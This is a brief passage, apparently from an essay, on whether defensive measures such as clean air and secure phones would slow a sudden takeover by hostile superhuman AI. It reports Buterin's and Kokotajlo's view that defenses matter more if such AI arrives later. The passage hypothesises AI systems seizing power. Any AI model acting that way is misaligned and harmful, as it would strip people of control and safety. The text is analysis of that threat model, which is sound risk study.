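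Good defenses could still make a sudden takeover much riskier for the AI and give people time to respond. Buterin and Kokotajlo think defenses will be more useful if superhuman AI arrives later, and Buterin supports slowing AI development for this reason. But if every leading AI is hostile, clean air and secure phones would help people survive longer without giving them an obvious way to win.
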